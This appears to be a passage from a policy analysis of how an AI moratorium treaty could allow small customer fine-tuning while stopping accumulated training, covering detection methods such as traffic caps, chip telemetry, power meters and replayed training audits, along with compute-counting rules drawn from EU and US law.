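### Separate adapters and a shared lineage

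Most customer fine-tuning doesn't accumulate at all. By 2023, according to *S-LoRA* (2023), people had already made hundreds of thousands of adapters for language and image models, and the system it describes could serve thousands of them from one base model. If 1,000 companies each have an adapter, the provider has 1,000 versions of the model:

W0 + B1A1, W0 + B2A2, … , W0 + B1000A1000

Each adapter is one small update away from the base model. The airline's adapter doesn't improve the bank's model. A provider could make the whole service more versatile by sending each question to the adapter that suits it best, but no adapter could build on another's training.

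If a provider updates a model every day, the model's weights after a year are the starting weights, W0, plus the sum of 365 changes, each made to the result of the previous one. A model together with every version derived from it is called a model lineage, and here the lineage is a single long chain.

The total computation on a cluster can be misleading about which case is which:

| Use of the 70-billion-parameter model | Total FLOP | Most that any one version has received |
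|---|---|---|
| 1,000 customers, one ticket-sized job each | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^19 |
| One model, one ticket-sized update a day for a year | 4.6 × 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

The 1,000 customers together use nearly three times as much computation, but the model with daily updates has changed far more. An inspector who looked only at the cluster's total computation would worry about the customers instead of that model. Customers can also build chains of updates, for example through Google's continuous tuning. A company that fine-tuned its helpdesk model every month for three years would have a chain of 36 updates, which is still tiny in total.

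### Pooled learning

In pooled learning, a provider uses data from many customers to improve one model that they all share. It can train on their conversations, their reactions to the model's answers, or answers written by their own tuned models. The customers' updates are then no longer separate. Suppose 10,000 companies each have 10 million tokens of support tickets. Training on each company's tickets separately would produce 10,000 harmless helpdesk adapters. If the provider instead trained the shared model once on all 100 billion tokens, it would use 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, four times the MIRI draft's limit for unreported training, and every user of the model would get the result.

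*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes one such loop. The provider collects records of the model's work in users' environments, and a program extracts general lessons from them. The provider trains the model on its own servers to absorb those lessons, then sends the updated model back to users. A better model should produce more useful records for the next round.

Cursor already does something like this with Composer. Because feedback from real users is noisy, Jackson and colleagues need large batches to make any progress, so each cycle uses billions of tokens. They also try to train each version only on data that version generated, because older data makes it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps. The method therefore favors companies with many users and a fast update cycle, and a provider with a few small customers couldn't easily copy it.

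Cursor is also looking at versions of Composer for particular organizations or kinds of work. These would partly reverse the pooling, since an organization's feedback would mainly improve its own version. So for a treaty, the difference between a customer's adapter and a shared model depends on where the data goes after each job, which a provider can change without changing anything on its chips.

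### Evidence from frontier models

The successful experiments with repeated low-rank training used models of at most 7 billion parameters. Even Gurung and Campbell's longest run would have taken about 9 × 10^20 FLOP with ordinary training, less than a tenth of what the MIRI draft lets a single run use without being reported. The studies of loss of plasticity used smaller models still. Nobody has published a controlled comparison between training a frontier model in a single run and giving it the same amount of training in hundreds of small updates.

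AI companies' release histories are suggestive but hard to interpret. Anthropic's successive versions of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same pretraining loss and steadily higher scores, so later training did keep producing better models. But Anthropic may have returned to the same pretrained model each time and trained it better and for longer, instead of updating the previous version. Cursor seems to have done this with Composer 2.5, which it built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, using more training and harder tasks. Composer 2.5 nearly matched the best models of the time on Cursor's own programming benchmark, scoring 63.2 percent to Claude Opus 4.7's 64.8, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. This shows how much later training can improve an open model, but Cursor did that training on a large scale.

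Composer's five-hour cycle is the best public example of frequent updates to a large commercial model. Cursor has reported small gains from it, but not how much they add up to over a year. The total might keep growing or level off once the model has learned what its users like.

It therefore takes some extrapolation to say that a long series of updates could do for a frontier model what one large run would. The extrapolation seems reasonable if one company controls the whole series, chooses the data with a goal in mind and uses methods that limit forgetting. The series would also need about as much total computation as the large run. The evidence suggests that adapters trained separately by customers would not add up in this way, since merging them causes interference and quickly diminishing returns. Shravan found that repeated merging failed at 120 billion parameters, which is a reason not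 to assume that small experiments will scale. But when Shravan kept training a single adapter on the same model without merging it, the loss continued to fall.

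## Whether inspectors can tell permitted updates from prohibited training

Under an allowance, a provider may run the support-ticket job but may not keep training the same model for months. Both jobs consist of forward passes, backward passes and weight changes on the same chips. They differ in scale and in what the provider does with the result, so inspectors need a way to observe both. Most monitoring tools that researchers have built so far are for the easier task of catching training on a cluster that should be doing none.

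### Traffic between servers

A large training run has to exchange gradients between servers after each step, but inference does not. A cap on traffic between servers should therefore drastically slow large training runs without slowing inference.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a prototype of such a cap in July 2026, using two servers with two A100s each (the A100 is an older Nvidia AI chip). Training sent about 1 GB per second between the servers, and inference sent about 10 kB per second. They propose a limit of 1 MB per second, which is 100 times the inference traffic and a thousandth of the training traffic. Image generation came closest to the limit of the inference jobs, with bursts of about 700 kB per second. Loading a model onto the chips exceeds the limit, so a treaty would need an exception for loading.

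The training jobs in these tests were fine-tuning, including one that trained Llama 3.1 8B for 400 steps. So the method can detect fine-tuning when a job runs across two servers, but most customer jobs need only one. Training an adapter for the 70-billion-parameter model takes only slightly more memory than serving it, and a server with eight H100s has more than enough. If the ticket job ran on one server, a meter on the cables between servers would register nothing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their limit doesn't prevent small training runs inside a cluster. They also warn that LoRA sends less traffic because it trains few weights, and that reinforcement learning (RL) is largely inference, but they leave both problems for future work.

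This blind spot is partly welcome under an allowance, since small jobs can go ahead without setting off alarms. Its danger depends on how much training a group of chips can do without outside help. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and slow links to everything else. At the speed MIRI's drafters assume, 128 H100s would reach the draft's reporting level of 10^22 FLOP in 22 hours and its post-training ban at 10^23 FLOP in about nine days. Eight H100s would take 15 days to reach the reporting level and 146 days to reach the ban. Slow links between small groups would therefore limit the size of a run fairly well. But one copy of a very large model can occupy dozens of chips, so drafters can't make the groups as small as they might like.

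The prototype also runs as software on the operator's own machines. That may be enough for a company that wants to demonstrate good faith, but rival governments would need something much more secure.

### Readings from the chips

Nvidia's chips already report how busy they are, how much memory and power they use, their temperature, their clock speeds and how much data moves in and out. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests whether such readings reveal training. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine signals once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The runs included training, inference and other work, such as scientific simulation and video rendering. A classifier that takes a vote among 400 decision trees distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty.

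Rahman and Tajdari also give a physical reason to expect such methods to keep working. The backward pass makes training on a given number of tokens take roughly three times as much energy as running inference on them. An operator can spread that energy use over time but can't avoid it without giving up the weight updates.

The argument is weaker for adapters because LoRA takes only about twice as much computation per token as inference, rather than three times as much. The comparison also assumes that the inspector knows how many tokens the chip processed, which none of the nine signals measures. Only 42 of the 867 training runs were ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, although that is the kind of training an inference cluster is most likely to do. The classifier also did worse on some kinds of work that the researchers had disguised.

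Even a small error rate matters at the scale of a large cluster. The classifier mistook other work for training about 3 percent of the time. If it made the same error on a cluster of 10,000 H100s that did nothing but inference for a year, it would report

10,000 × 8,760 × 0.0306 ≈ 2.7 million chip-hours

of training that never happened. At the drafters' chip speed, that is about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, half as much again as pre-training the 70-billion-parameter model took. The error rate in ordinary service could be far lower, because the classifier made no mistakes on new, undisguised work when it had learned from all nine chip models. Inspectors could also require a higher score before they count something as training, though they would then miss more of the real thing.

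Correct alarms are a bigger problem than false ones. If the treaty allows fine-tuning, a provider with hundreds of customer fine-tuning jobs a day will set off hundreds of alarms that correctly detect training, and the classifier can't tell which of those jobs are legal.

Inspectors also need to be able to trust the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume hardware that stops the operator from altering the readings before they reach the inspector, but that hardware doesn't exist yet.

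### Current and power meters

Inspectors can attach their own sensors instead of relying on the operator's readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip. They recorded the current for 17 open models during inference, full fine-tuning and LoRA, and for 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier used five seconds of current to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on.

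Training is easiest to recognize when the optimizer updates the weights, because the chip is then mostly moving numbers in and out of memory and its power use dips. LoRA updates far fewer numbers, so the dip is shorter and harder to detect. The classifier put LoRA and full fine-tuning in the same category, so it wasn't designed to distinguish them.

A longer power recording contains more information. According to *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of power recordings from AI chips, fine-tuning has a start-up phase followed by a regular loop, with large drops in power when the program saves a checkpoint. During serving, power swings repeatedly as the chips alternate between reading prompts and generating text. An inspector could perhaps count training steps from such a recording. But converting steps into FLOP also requires the model's size and the number of tokens per step, which a power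 meter doesn't measure.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns only from recordings of the work the operator has declared and flags anything that looks different. In a test with one small model on one chip, the declared work was inference and idling. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

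That would suit a freeze well, but under an allowance fine-tuning is declared work too, so recordings of it have to go into the reference set. Kimpson found that a monitor whose reference set contains training can stop flagging other training. The reference set also has to cover every kind of declared work. When Kimpson left out the phase in which a model reads its prompt, the monitor flagged all of that work. Customers choose different base models, adapter sizes and batch sizes, so a complete set of fine-tuning recordings might be very large.

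Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which inspectors must investigate but which doesn't establish a violation. That seems the right way to treat an alarm from any of these sensors.

A single power meter for a whole data center may come closest to what inspectors need to enforce an allowance for small training jobs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates using such a meter to detect the rhythm in power use from a large synchronized training run, which repeats about once a second. The simulation includes small jobs as part of normal activity. The main workload accounts for 90 percent of peak AI power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. If the operator does not try to hide the training, the method detects at least 96 percent of large training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

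So a meter might detect a large run without flagging small ones. But all the evidence comes from simulations, and other work with a similar rhythm also triggers the detector. The method is better suited to catching a new pre-training run than to enforcing a post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, because a run of that size doesn't need most of a large data center.

### Rerunning a declared job

A treaty could also require providers to declare every training job and let inspectors rerun parts of it. For the ticket job, the declaration would include the fingerprint of the base model, the training program and its settings, the tickets in the order the program used them, and the finished adapter.

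In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) built a system of this kind for LoRA. The provider commits to the base model and settings before training starts. During training, its program records a fingerprint of every step and regularly saves a checkpoint. Each checkpoint has to include the optimizer's running averages and the state of the random number generator, because the weights alone aren't enough to continue the run exactly. The auditor chooses steps at random only after the provider has sealed the records. For each step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, repeats the training from there and compares the results.

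Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 training steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every one matched exactly. In another test, they planted false records in a 100-step training job that took about six minutes. The auditor's random checks found one of them in about two and a half minutes. To get an exact match, the provider has to use slower, repeatable arithmetic, and the auditor needs the same type of chip and the same software. The slower arithmetic and the record-keeping together added 13 to 50 percent to the training time of a 7-billion-parameter model.

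Checking a random sample of training steps is much more likely to expose falsification when many steps have been altered than when few have. If the auditor picks 10 of 200 steps, the chance of picking a particular altered step is 5 percent. With ten altered steps, the chance of picking at least one is 41 percent. This is tolerable for a treaty, since one altered step out of 200 is unlikely to turn a helpdesk adapter into something dangerous.

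Adapter training is also much easier to check than full fine-tuning because its checkpoints are smaller. A checkpoint needs about 12 bytes for each trained parameter, which is 3.2 GB for the support-ticket adapter and 840 GB for the whole 70-billion-parameter model. If the provider saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, the adapter's checkpoints would take up about 120 GB in total, compared with 32 TB for full fine-tuning.

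RL jobs are harder to inspect because the model generates its training data as it goes, so inspectors would have to check the attempts and their scores as well as the weight updates. One of the main safeguards against false training records is to put the data in a random order that the inspector can verify, but Baker and colleagues note that this doesn't work with data generated during training.

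Inspectors may eventually be able to replace the rerun with a mathematical proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls adapters the natural starting point for proofs of training, because the large base model stays fixed. It also explains that a system can combine the proofs of individual steps into one certificate. The protocol in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* limits the number of batches and passes through the data, so a valid proof would also show that the training that produced the declared adapter stayed within those limits.

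Neither method covers work the provider never declared. A successful audit with Xia and colleagues' system shows that the checked steps match the records, but not how much computation the provider used in total. Inspectors would still need sensors to look for unrecorded jobs.

### From detecting training to measuring it

An allowance, unlike a freeze, requires inspectors to measure how much training took place. For a declared job, they can calculate this easily once they have confirmed the model's size and the number of tokens. Showing that nothing else ran is harder. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which the operator lists everything its chips did, inspectors check a sample of the list, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

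Chip-hours are a poor measure of FLOP. According to Baker and colleagues, real work achieves anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of a chip's theoretical speed. The LoRA version of the ticket job would take 2.4 H100-hours at half the theoretical speed and 5.9 at a fifth. An inspector who knew only that a job had used 5.9 H100-hours couldn't tell whether it was this job running at a fifth of the theoretical speed or a job with two and a half times as many FLOP running at half.

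It is easier to show that a job was small. Even at full theoretical speed, in the low-precision format that the drafters use for their estimates, an H100 would need about 1,400 hours to reach the reporting level of 10^22 FLOP. A job that occupied fewer H100-hours must have stayed below that level, however efficient its program. Inspectors could confirm this with a reliable record of which chips were in use and for how long, without seeing any code or data.

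The same reasoning is much less reassuring for a whole cluster. If the operator of 10,000 H100s accounted for 99 percent of its chip-hours, the other 1 percent could still be used for enough training in a year to exceed the draft's post-training limit many times over. A rival government may therefore not be satisfied with accounting that an auditor would consider excellent.

### The customer's data

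Sensors have the advantage of not revealing what the model is learning. Rerunning a job requires the training data, and the support tickets contain names, complaints and perhaps account details. Xia and colleagues' auditor needs access to the model, the checkpoints and the selected batches. Under the MIRI draft, Chinese inspectors could end up handling an American company's weights and its customers' support tickets, or the reverse. Many companies would give up fine-tuning rather than allow this.

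Baker and colleagues suggest running the checks on computers that both sides have inspected and physically secured, and that can send out only a very short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". Another option is Confidential Computing, a feature of some chips that lets only an agreed program read the data. The UK AI Security Institute has tried using it to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology nonprofit. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break into current versions, which is a serious objection when the attacker might be a government.

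Somebody also has to keep the data until the inspectors have finished. This conflicts with the "zero data retention" that some AI companies offer their customers. Baker and colleagues list several ways to limit the damage:

- Customers could store their own data and hand it over only on request.
- The provider could delete it after a few days if inspectors found no discrepancy.
- Inspectors could choose a small random sample for the provider to keep, without seeing the data first.
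- For inference, inspectors could take the word of anyone with only a small amount of data, because a large violation would then need a great many people to collude.

The last idea would suit the ticket job if a treaty extended it to fine-tuning, but inspectors would lose their check on small datasets. Retaining data would also be a smaller change for fine-tuning than for ordinary chats, because companies often already keep training data for debugging and repeat runs.

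Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid most of this, but they would hide the subject of the tickets along with their text. Inspectors would know that the provider had trained on the declared data, but not whether that data was helpdesk letters or virology papers, unless someone trustworthy had examined the dataset beforehand.

### What inspectors can distinguish today

| Distinction | Sensors | Declared records, partly rerun |
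|---|---|---|
| Training or serving | Yes in tests, mostly on single chips and small clusters | Only for declared work |
| Large or small | Roughly, from chip-hours and network limits | Yes, for declared jobs |
| One lineage or many | No | Yes, if the records are complete |
| Customer work or capability research | No | Partly |

None of these tools is ready for an agreement between rival states. Training leaves a clear physical trace, so the first row depends mainly on building secure sensors and testing them on large clusters. An inspector can recognize a very large run more easily than a moderately large one, so a limit far above ordinary customer work is easier to enforce than one just above it.

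The third row matters because a thousand adapters for separate customers and a thousand successive updates to one model could produce much the same power readings. Inspectors can easily use records to tell them apart. If each declaration gives the fingerprints of the starting and finished weights, a simple program can link the jobs into chains. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking that a model in large-scale use has a declared training history. Inspectors could then start from the model that users actually receive and trace it back, so they would not need to have noticed every training job. The history would have to include merges, even though they involve no training.

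Purpose is the hardest to check. Inspectors, or an AI model working for them inside a secured computer, could read a sample of the data to see whether it looks like helpdesk tickets. Baker and colleagues add that third parties could confirm that they supplied the data. The software company could do this for its tickets, but it can't know whether the provider later used them to train its own next model. To find out, inspectors would need the records of the provider's later training jobs and its internal compute logs, or an employee willing to tell them.

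## Counting rules and where an allowance could be drawn

Inspectors can measure a single declared job fairly well, but a treaty also has to specify which jobs to add together. Several AI laws already have counting rules for modified models. Lawmakers wrote these rules to decide who must provide documents and safety reports, so the limits are far too high for a moratorium, but some of the counting methods are worth borrowing.

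### How existing laws count later training

In the European Union, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can take on legal duties as the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is

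(6.3 × 10^24) / 3 ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

or 5 trillion tokens of full fine-tuning. It is 21 times the MIRI draft's limit on post-training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. So would some very consequential training. Turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1-Zero took somewhere between 0.4 and 4 percent of V3's training compute, depending on the estimate. The guidelines aren't binding, and the underlying question is whether the model has changed significantly, so the Commission could still treat such a case differently.

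The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given dataset takes more compute on a larger model, and it wanted to treat people who modify large and small models equally. A treaty against superintelligence has a reason to be stricter with those who modify large models. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a limit of one third would be 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about five times the compute needed to pre-train the 70-billion-parameter model.

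If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for models that pose systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other models. The 70-billion-parameter model falls just short of the 10^25 FLOP at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Its threshold would then be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, 63 times lower than for a modifier who knew the model's training compute.

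The one-third test applies only to those who modify someone else's model. If the original provider keeps training its model, the European Commission treats every later version as the same model, partly because distillation, quantization and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, an earlier draft was stricter and would have counted a provider's own changes as a distinct model once they used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 7 billion tokens on the 70-billion-parameter model. Under the final rules, the provider still has to track the model's total compute and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass 10^25 FLOP. A moratorium would need the opposite emphasis, because the owner of a leading model is the company best placed to keep improving it.

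It is also unclear who counts as the modifier in the support-ticket job. The software company supplies the tickets and orders the training, but the AI provider holds the weights. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that control over the weights may be important. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the EU's AI Office also considers operational control over the resulting system in a separate FAQ. If the AI provider is the modifier, the ticket adapter is part of the lifecycle of the provider's own model.

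The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes no change to the treatment of modified models. The thresholds may still change, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of them among the Commission's plans for the year.

Two American states count later training toward a model's compute total. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (RL) or other material modification. A March 2026 amendment to New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, copied California's definition almost word for word. The act originally also covered models distilled from a frontier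 model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed this provision, so a company that trains a model to copy a frontier model apparently doesn't have to count the compute used to train the original.

A running total that includes the base model's training compute could have made every fine-tuning customer a frontier developer, because even a ten-minute job on a model already above 10^26 FLOP produces another model above 10^26 FLOP. The New York State Senate's amended text avoids this by covering only developers who have used, or intend to use, that much compute themselves.

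The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had earlier proposed a separate limit for fine-tuning. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have become a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, it would have counted as a derivative, and the original developer's safety duties would have extended to it. The MIRI draft also has a separate limit for post-training, set at one three-hundredth of SB 1047's threshold for operations.

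For the 70-billion-parameter model, the rules in force or about to take effect would apply after very different amounts of further training:

| Rule | Further training needed | Compared with the MIRI draft's 10^23 limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU, outside modifier | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 21 times |
| EU, outside modifier who can't estimate the original compute | 3.3 × 10^22 | One-third |
| EU, original provider reaching 10^25 in total | 3.7 × 10^24 | 37 times |
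| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, reaching 10^26 in total | 9.4 × 10^25 | About 940 times |

### One limit counted five ways

The MIRI draft applies its limits to each training run. Article IV, which sets out the bans, has no rule for when several runs count as one. Article II defines a run as a "computational process" that optimizes a model's parameters. Its examples include iterative self-play and large hyperparameter searches, both of which consist of many smaller rounds of training. An inspector could therefore argue that daily updates to a model are one long run. The operator could reply that each run ends when the system saves the new weights.

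Under Article II, Scher and colleagues would presume that any unauthorized development above the limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. Article V forbids countries from splitting up groups of chips so that each part stays below the size at which monitoring begins. There is no similar rule against splitting up training, but it would be easy to add one.

Two hypothetical providers show why the unit of counting matters. Both serve the 70-billion-parameter model.

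- One provider trains 5,000 separate LoRA adapters in a year, one for each customer, and each job is as large as the ticket job. That is 5,000 × (8.4 × 10^18) = 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP.
- The other retrains all the model's weights on a billion tokens every day, always starting from the previous day's version. Each update takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The total passes 10^22 FLOP after 24 days and 10^23 after 238, and reaches 1.5 × 10^23 by the end of the year.

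Under the MIRI draft's limits, five ways of counting would give these results:

| Unit of counting | 5,000 customer adapters | One model updated daily |
|---|---|---|
| Each run | 8.4 × 10^18, no report | 4.2 × 10^20, no report |
| Each customer | 8.4 × 10^18, no report | Depends on who the customer is |
| The whole lineage | 4.2 × 10^22, report and approval | 1.5 × 10^23, banned |
| Each version's line of descent | 8.4 × 10^18, no report | 1.5 × 10^23, banned |
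| Each facility | 4.2 × 10^22, report and approval | 1.5 × 10^23, banned |

Counting each run separately lets the daily updates continue indefinitely. At that pace, the provider would do 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of extra training in ten years, 15 times the supposed maximum, without filing a report.

Counting by customer works well for the adapters but badly for the daily model. If the provider counts as its own customer, it breaks the limit on day 239. If the customers are instead a million people whose conversations it trains on, each accounts for only about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP a year, and none comes close to the limit. A treaty would also have to specify whether a bank and its twenty subsidiaries are one customer or twenty-one.

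A total for the whole lineage adds up every customer's adapter, even when the customers are unrelated. The 1,191st customer, in late March, would bring the total above 10^22 FLOP and need approval from both governments for a job identical to the 1,190 before it. In the third year, the lineage would reach 10^23 FLOP and nobody could fine-tune the model.

It makes more sense to count compute along one version's line of descent. A version's total is the compute of every training job that has contributed to its weights since the moratorium began, with each job counted once. The airline's adapter adds nothing to the bank's total, but each daily update adds to the total of the next version. Of the five units, only this one permits the customers' adapters and stops the daily-updated model.

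Facility totals are the easiest to check from chip-hours, but they mostly measure how busy a data center is. A large provider with thousands of harmless customers would hit the limit, while a provider that alternated its daily updates between two sites would stay below 10^23 FLOP at each site all year.

### What belongs in the total

The hardest question about RL is whether to count the compute used to generate the model's attempts as well as the compute used to train on them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider assessing whether its model poses systemic risk is expected to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes generating private synthetic data, so if the provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines don't mention RL attempts, but the same reasoning seems to apply. For models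 without systemic risk, providers count only compute that directly contributes to weight updates, which arguably excludes the attempts.

If the daily updates used RL, this choice would change the result a great deal:

| What counts | FLOP per day | Reaches 10^22 | Reaches 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 4.2 × 10^20 | Day 24 | Day 238 |
| Training and the attempts it uses | 5.6 × 10^20 | Day 18 | Day 179 |
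| Training and all attempts, if the provider keeps one in ten | 1.8 × 10^21 | Day 6 | Day 55 |

The broadest count seems right when a provider generates attempts specifically for training, since choosing the best ones is part of how the model improves. It doesn't work for live traffic. Suppose users receive 100 billion tokens of answers a day and the provider trains on the best billion. Counting all the answers it chose from would add

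2 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) = 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP

in a single day, so the provider would exceed the unreported allowance mainly by serving its customers.

A workable compromise is to count attempts that the provider generates for training and leave out answers that users asked for. The accounts that Dean and Larsen propose already separate the two. However, learning from users would then appear to use less compute than learning in simulation, so companies would have a reason to do more of it. A treaty that counted this way would need another rule to limit training on users' conversations.

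Synthetic data creates a similar problem. Under the EU guidelines, a provider doesn't have to count the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, because it may be impossible to distinguish that data from other public text. It also doesn't have to count the compute that trained a teacher model used in distillation. Leaving that out would matter a lot in a moratorium. The thousand worked examples used to train s1 took very little compute to generate, and their value came from the training of the Gemini model that generated them.

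A treaty could classify a model trained on another model's private output as a descendant of that model. The student would inherit the teacher's total since the moratorium began, so a company couldn't reset the count by moving what one version had learned into a fresh copy. Models that predate the moratorium would start from zero, and anyone could still use them as teachers.

Failed runs contribute nothing to a model that anyone uses. If the provider tries 20 learning rates for the ticket job and keeps one adapter, it has used 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, but the adapter's line of descent contains only 8.4 × 10^18. The Commission leaves out exploratory research and failed experiments if they improve a model only through what people learn from them, but the MIRI draft counts large hyperparameter searches as training.

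For an ordinary customer, it seems fair to ignore the 19 discarded adapters. But a research team could run thousands of small experiments, delete every model and keep a better training method. A count by line of descent would miss all of those experiments, while a facility total would include them. The total makes a poor cap, but it is still useful as a reason to inspect the records.

Merging is simpler to count. The Commission adds up the compute that trained all the combined weights, and a treaty could do the same, counting the shared base only once. A model that merged all 5,000 customer adapters would total 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP and need approval. This rule is probably stricter than necessary, since merging so many unrelated adapters tends to bring small gains, but inspectors wouldn't have to judge how well a merge worked.

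The owner of the base model can also use up its customers' allowance. Suppose a provider updates the base daily for 238 days and the software company then orders its ticket adapter. The adapter's line of descent already contains almost 10^23 FLOP, so a nine-minute job on support tickets might be illegal because of training the customer had no part in. Drafters could count the base and the adapters separately, each with its own limit. They could also require providers to offer customers a fixed version of the base.

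Compute figures will be approximate whatever the rule includes. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30 percent. At the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP, a 30 percent error is 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 71 days of updates to the daily model. A treaty that presumed bad intent from anyone who exceeded the limit would need a narrower margin of error or a warning level well below the limit.

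### Possible limits, one at a time

A limit on the total is only one way to draw an allowance. The table applies seven limits to the same two providers. Numbers and rules marked "illustrative" are examples chosen to show how each limit would work.

| Limit | 5,000 customer adapters | One model updated daily | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP in any line of descent | Allowed | Stops on day 24 | Running total as in SB 53; number illustrative |
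| 10^22 FLOP in any line per year | Allowed | Slows to 65 million tokens a day | Illustrative |
| Adapters of at most 300 million numbers | Allowed | Banned, unless it trains an adapter instead | Illustrative |
| No merging into the base | Allowed | Banned, unless it keeps its adapter separate | Illustrative |
| No pooling of customers' data | Allowed | Banned if it learns from users | Close to AI Futures Project's pledge |
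| Listed methods only | Allowed if LoRA is listed | Depends on the list | Scher and colleagues for runs above 10^22 FLOP; illustrative below |
| Capability retests that can trigger a stop | No tests needed | Seven tests in 152 days | Power to pause from Scher and colleagues; schedule illustrative |

A *lineage total*, which adds up the training along each line of descent, directly addresses accumulation. A company could run a ticket-sized LoRA job every day for more than three years before reaching a limit of 10^22 FLOP. The limit can't prevent a small update with a large effect, such as the s1 recipe, which uses less than 1 percent of it. Providers would have to record the parent of every version they serve, which most of them probably do already. The main drawback is that any service that keeps learning would eventually have to stop learning.

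A *time window* avoids that permanent stop by letting the allowance refill. It would suit a language-teaching company that wants to update its model every year with new expressions. But a yearly limit of 10^22 FLOP adds up to 10^23 over ten years, and nobody knows how long a moratorium would last. The window should also be rolling, covering the previous twelve months on any given day, because with a calendar year a provider could use two allowances within a few days around New Year.

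An *adapter size cap* mainly limits how much new information an update can hold. Training on a billion tokens of new text could fill an adapter of 300 million numbers in less than a day. A cap at that size would not restrict customers like the software company, whose adapters are smaller, and inspectors could check it from file sizes. But it would barely limit RL, which needs very few trained numbers.

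A *ban on merging* adapters into the base model keeps that model identical to the one the operator declared and slows the service only slightly for customers. But a provider could keep training one separate adapter for months, and Shravan's 120-billion-parameter model was still improving with this kind of training. The rule should also forbid training a second adapter on top of the first, which has much the same effect as merging.

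A *ban on pooling* would let each customer's data train only that customer's adapter. This would stop a company from using its whole customer base to improve one shared model, and it would close the loophole that would exist if user-requested answers didn't count as training compute. Cursor's Tab and Composer depend on pooled feedback, so their users would lose the steady improvements it brings. The ban wouldn't cover text that the provider buys or generates itself, and inspectors would have to rely on the provider's records to enforce it.

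A treaty could extend the MIRI draft's whitelist to small jobs, allowing only *listed methods*. This could keep out new techniques that get far more from the same compute. Providers that offer a fixed menu of settings, as Google does, could comply easily, but Thinking Machines' Tinker, where customers write their own training programs, would have to change a great deal. A list that left out RL would rule out the R1-Zero approach and the RL services that Google and AWS sell. It would still permit s1, which used ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

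Of these limits, only *capability retests* measure what an update did. A sensible schedule would test a line when its total reached 10^21 FLOP and each time it doubled after that. The 5,000 customers would never need a test, while the daily model would need seven by day 152. The daily model would then reach 10^23 FLOP 86 days later, before its next doubling, so the schedule should also set a maximum interval between tests, perhaps 30 days.

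Each test should compare the model with the version in service when the moratorium began. If inspectors compared it only with the last version they tested and allowed a gain of one point on Epoch's index each time, the model could gain seven points over seven tests, which is about six months of frontier progress.

Testers would also need to choose what to compare. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) considers several ways to measure whether a modification has changed a model's behavior enough for the EU to treat it as a new model: comparing the original and modified models' capability profiles, comparing their answers to individual questions, or using proxies such as training compute. Capability profiles would suit a moratorium best. The ticket adapter is supposed to change the model's answers, so a test that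 counted different answers would flag it even if the model had gained no dangerous ability.

### Two combined designs

Several of these limits cover each other's gaps, so a treaty would probably combine them. Two illustrative designs show the main choice.

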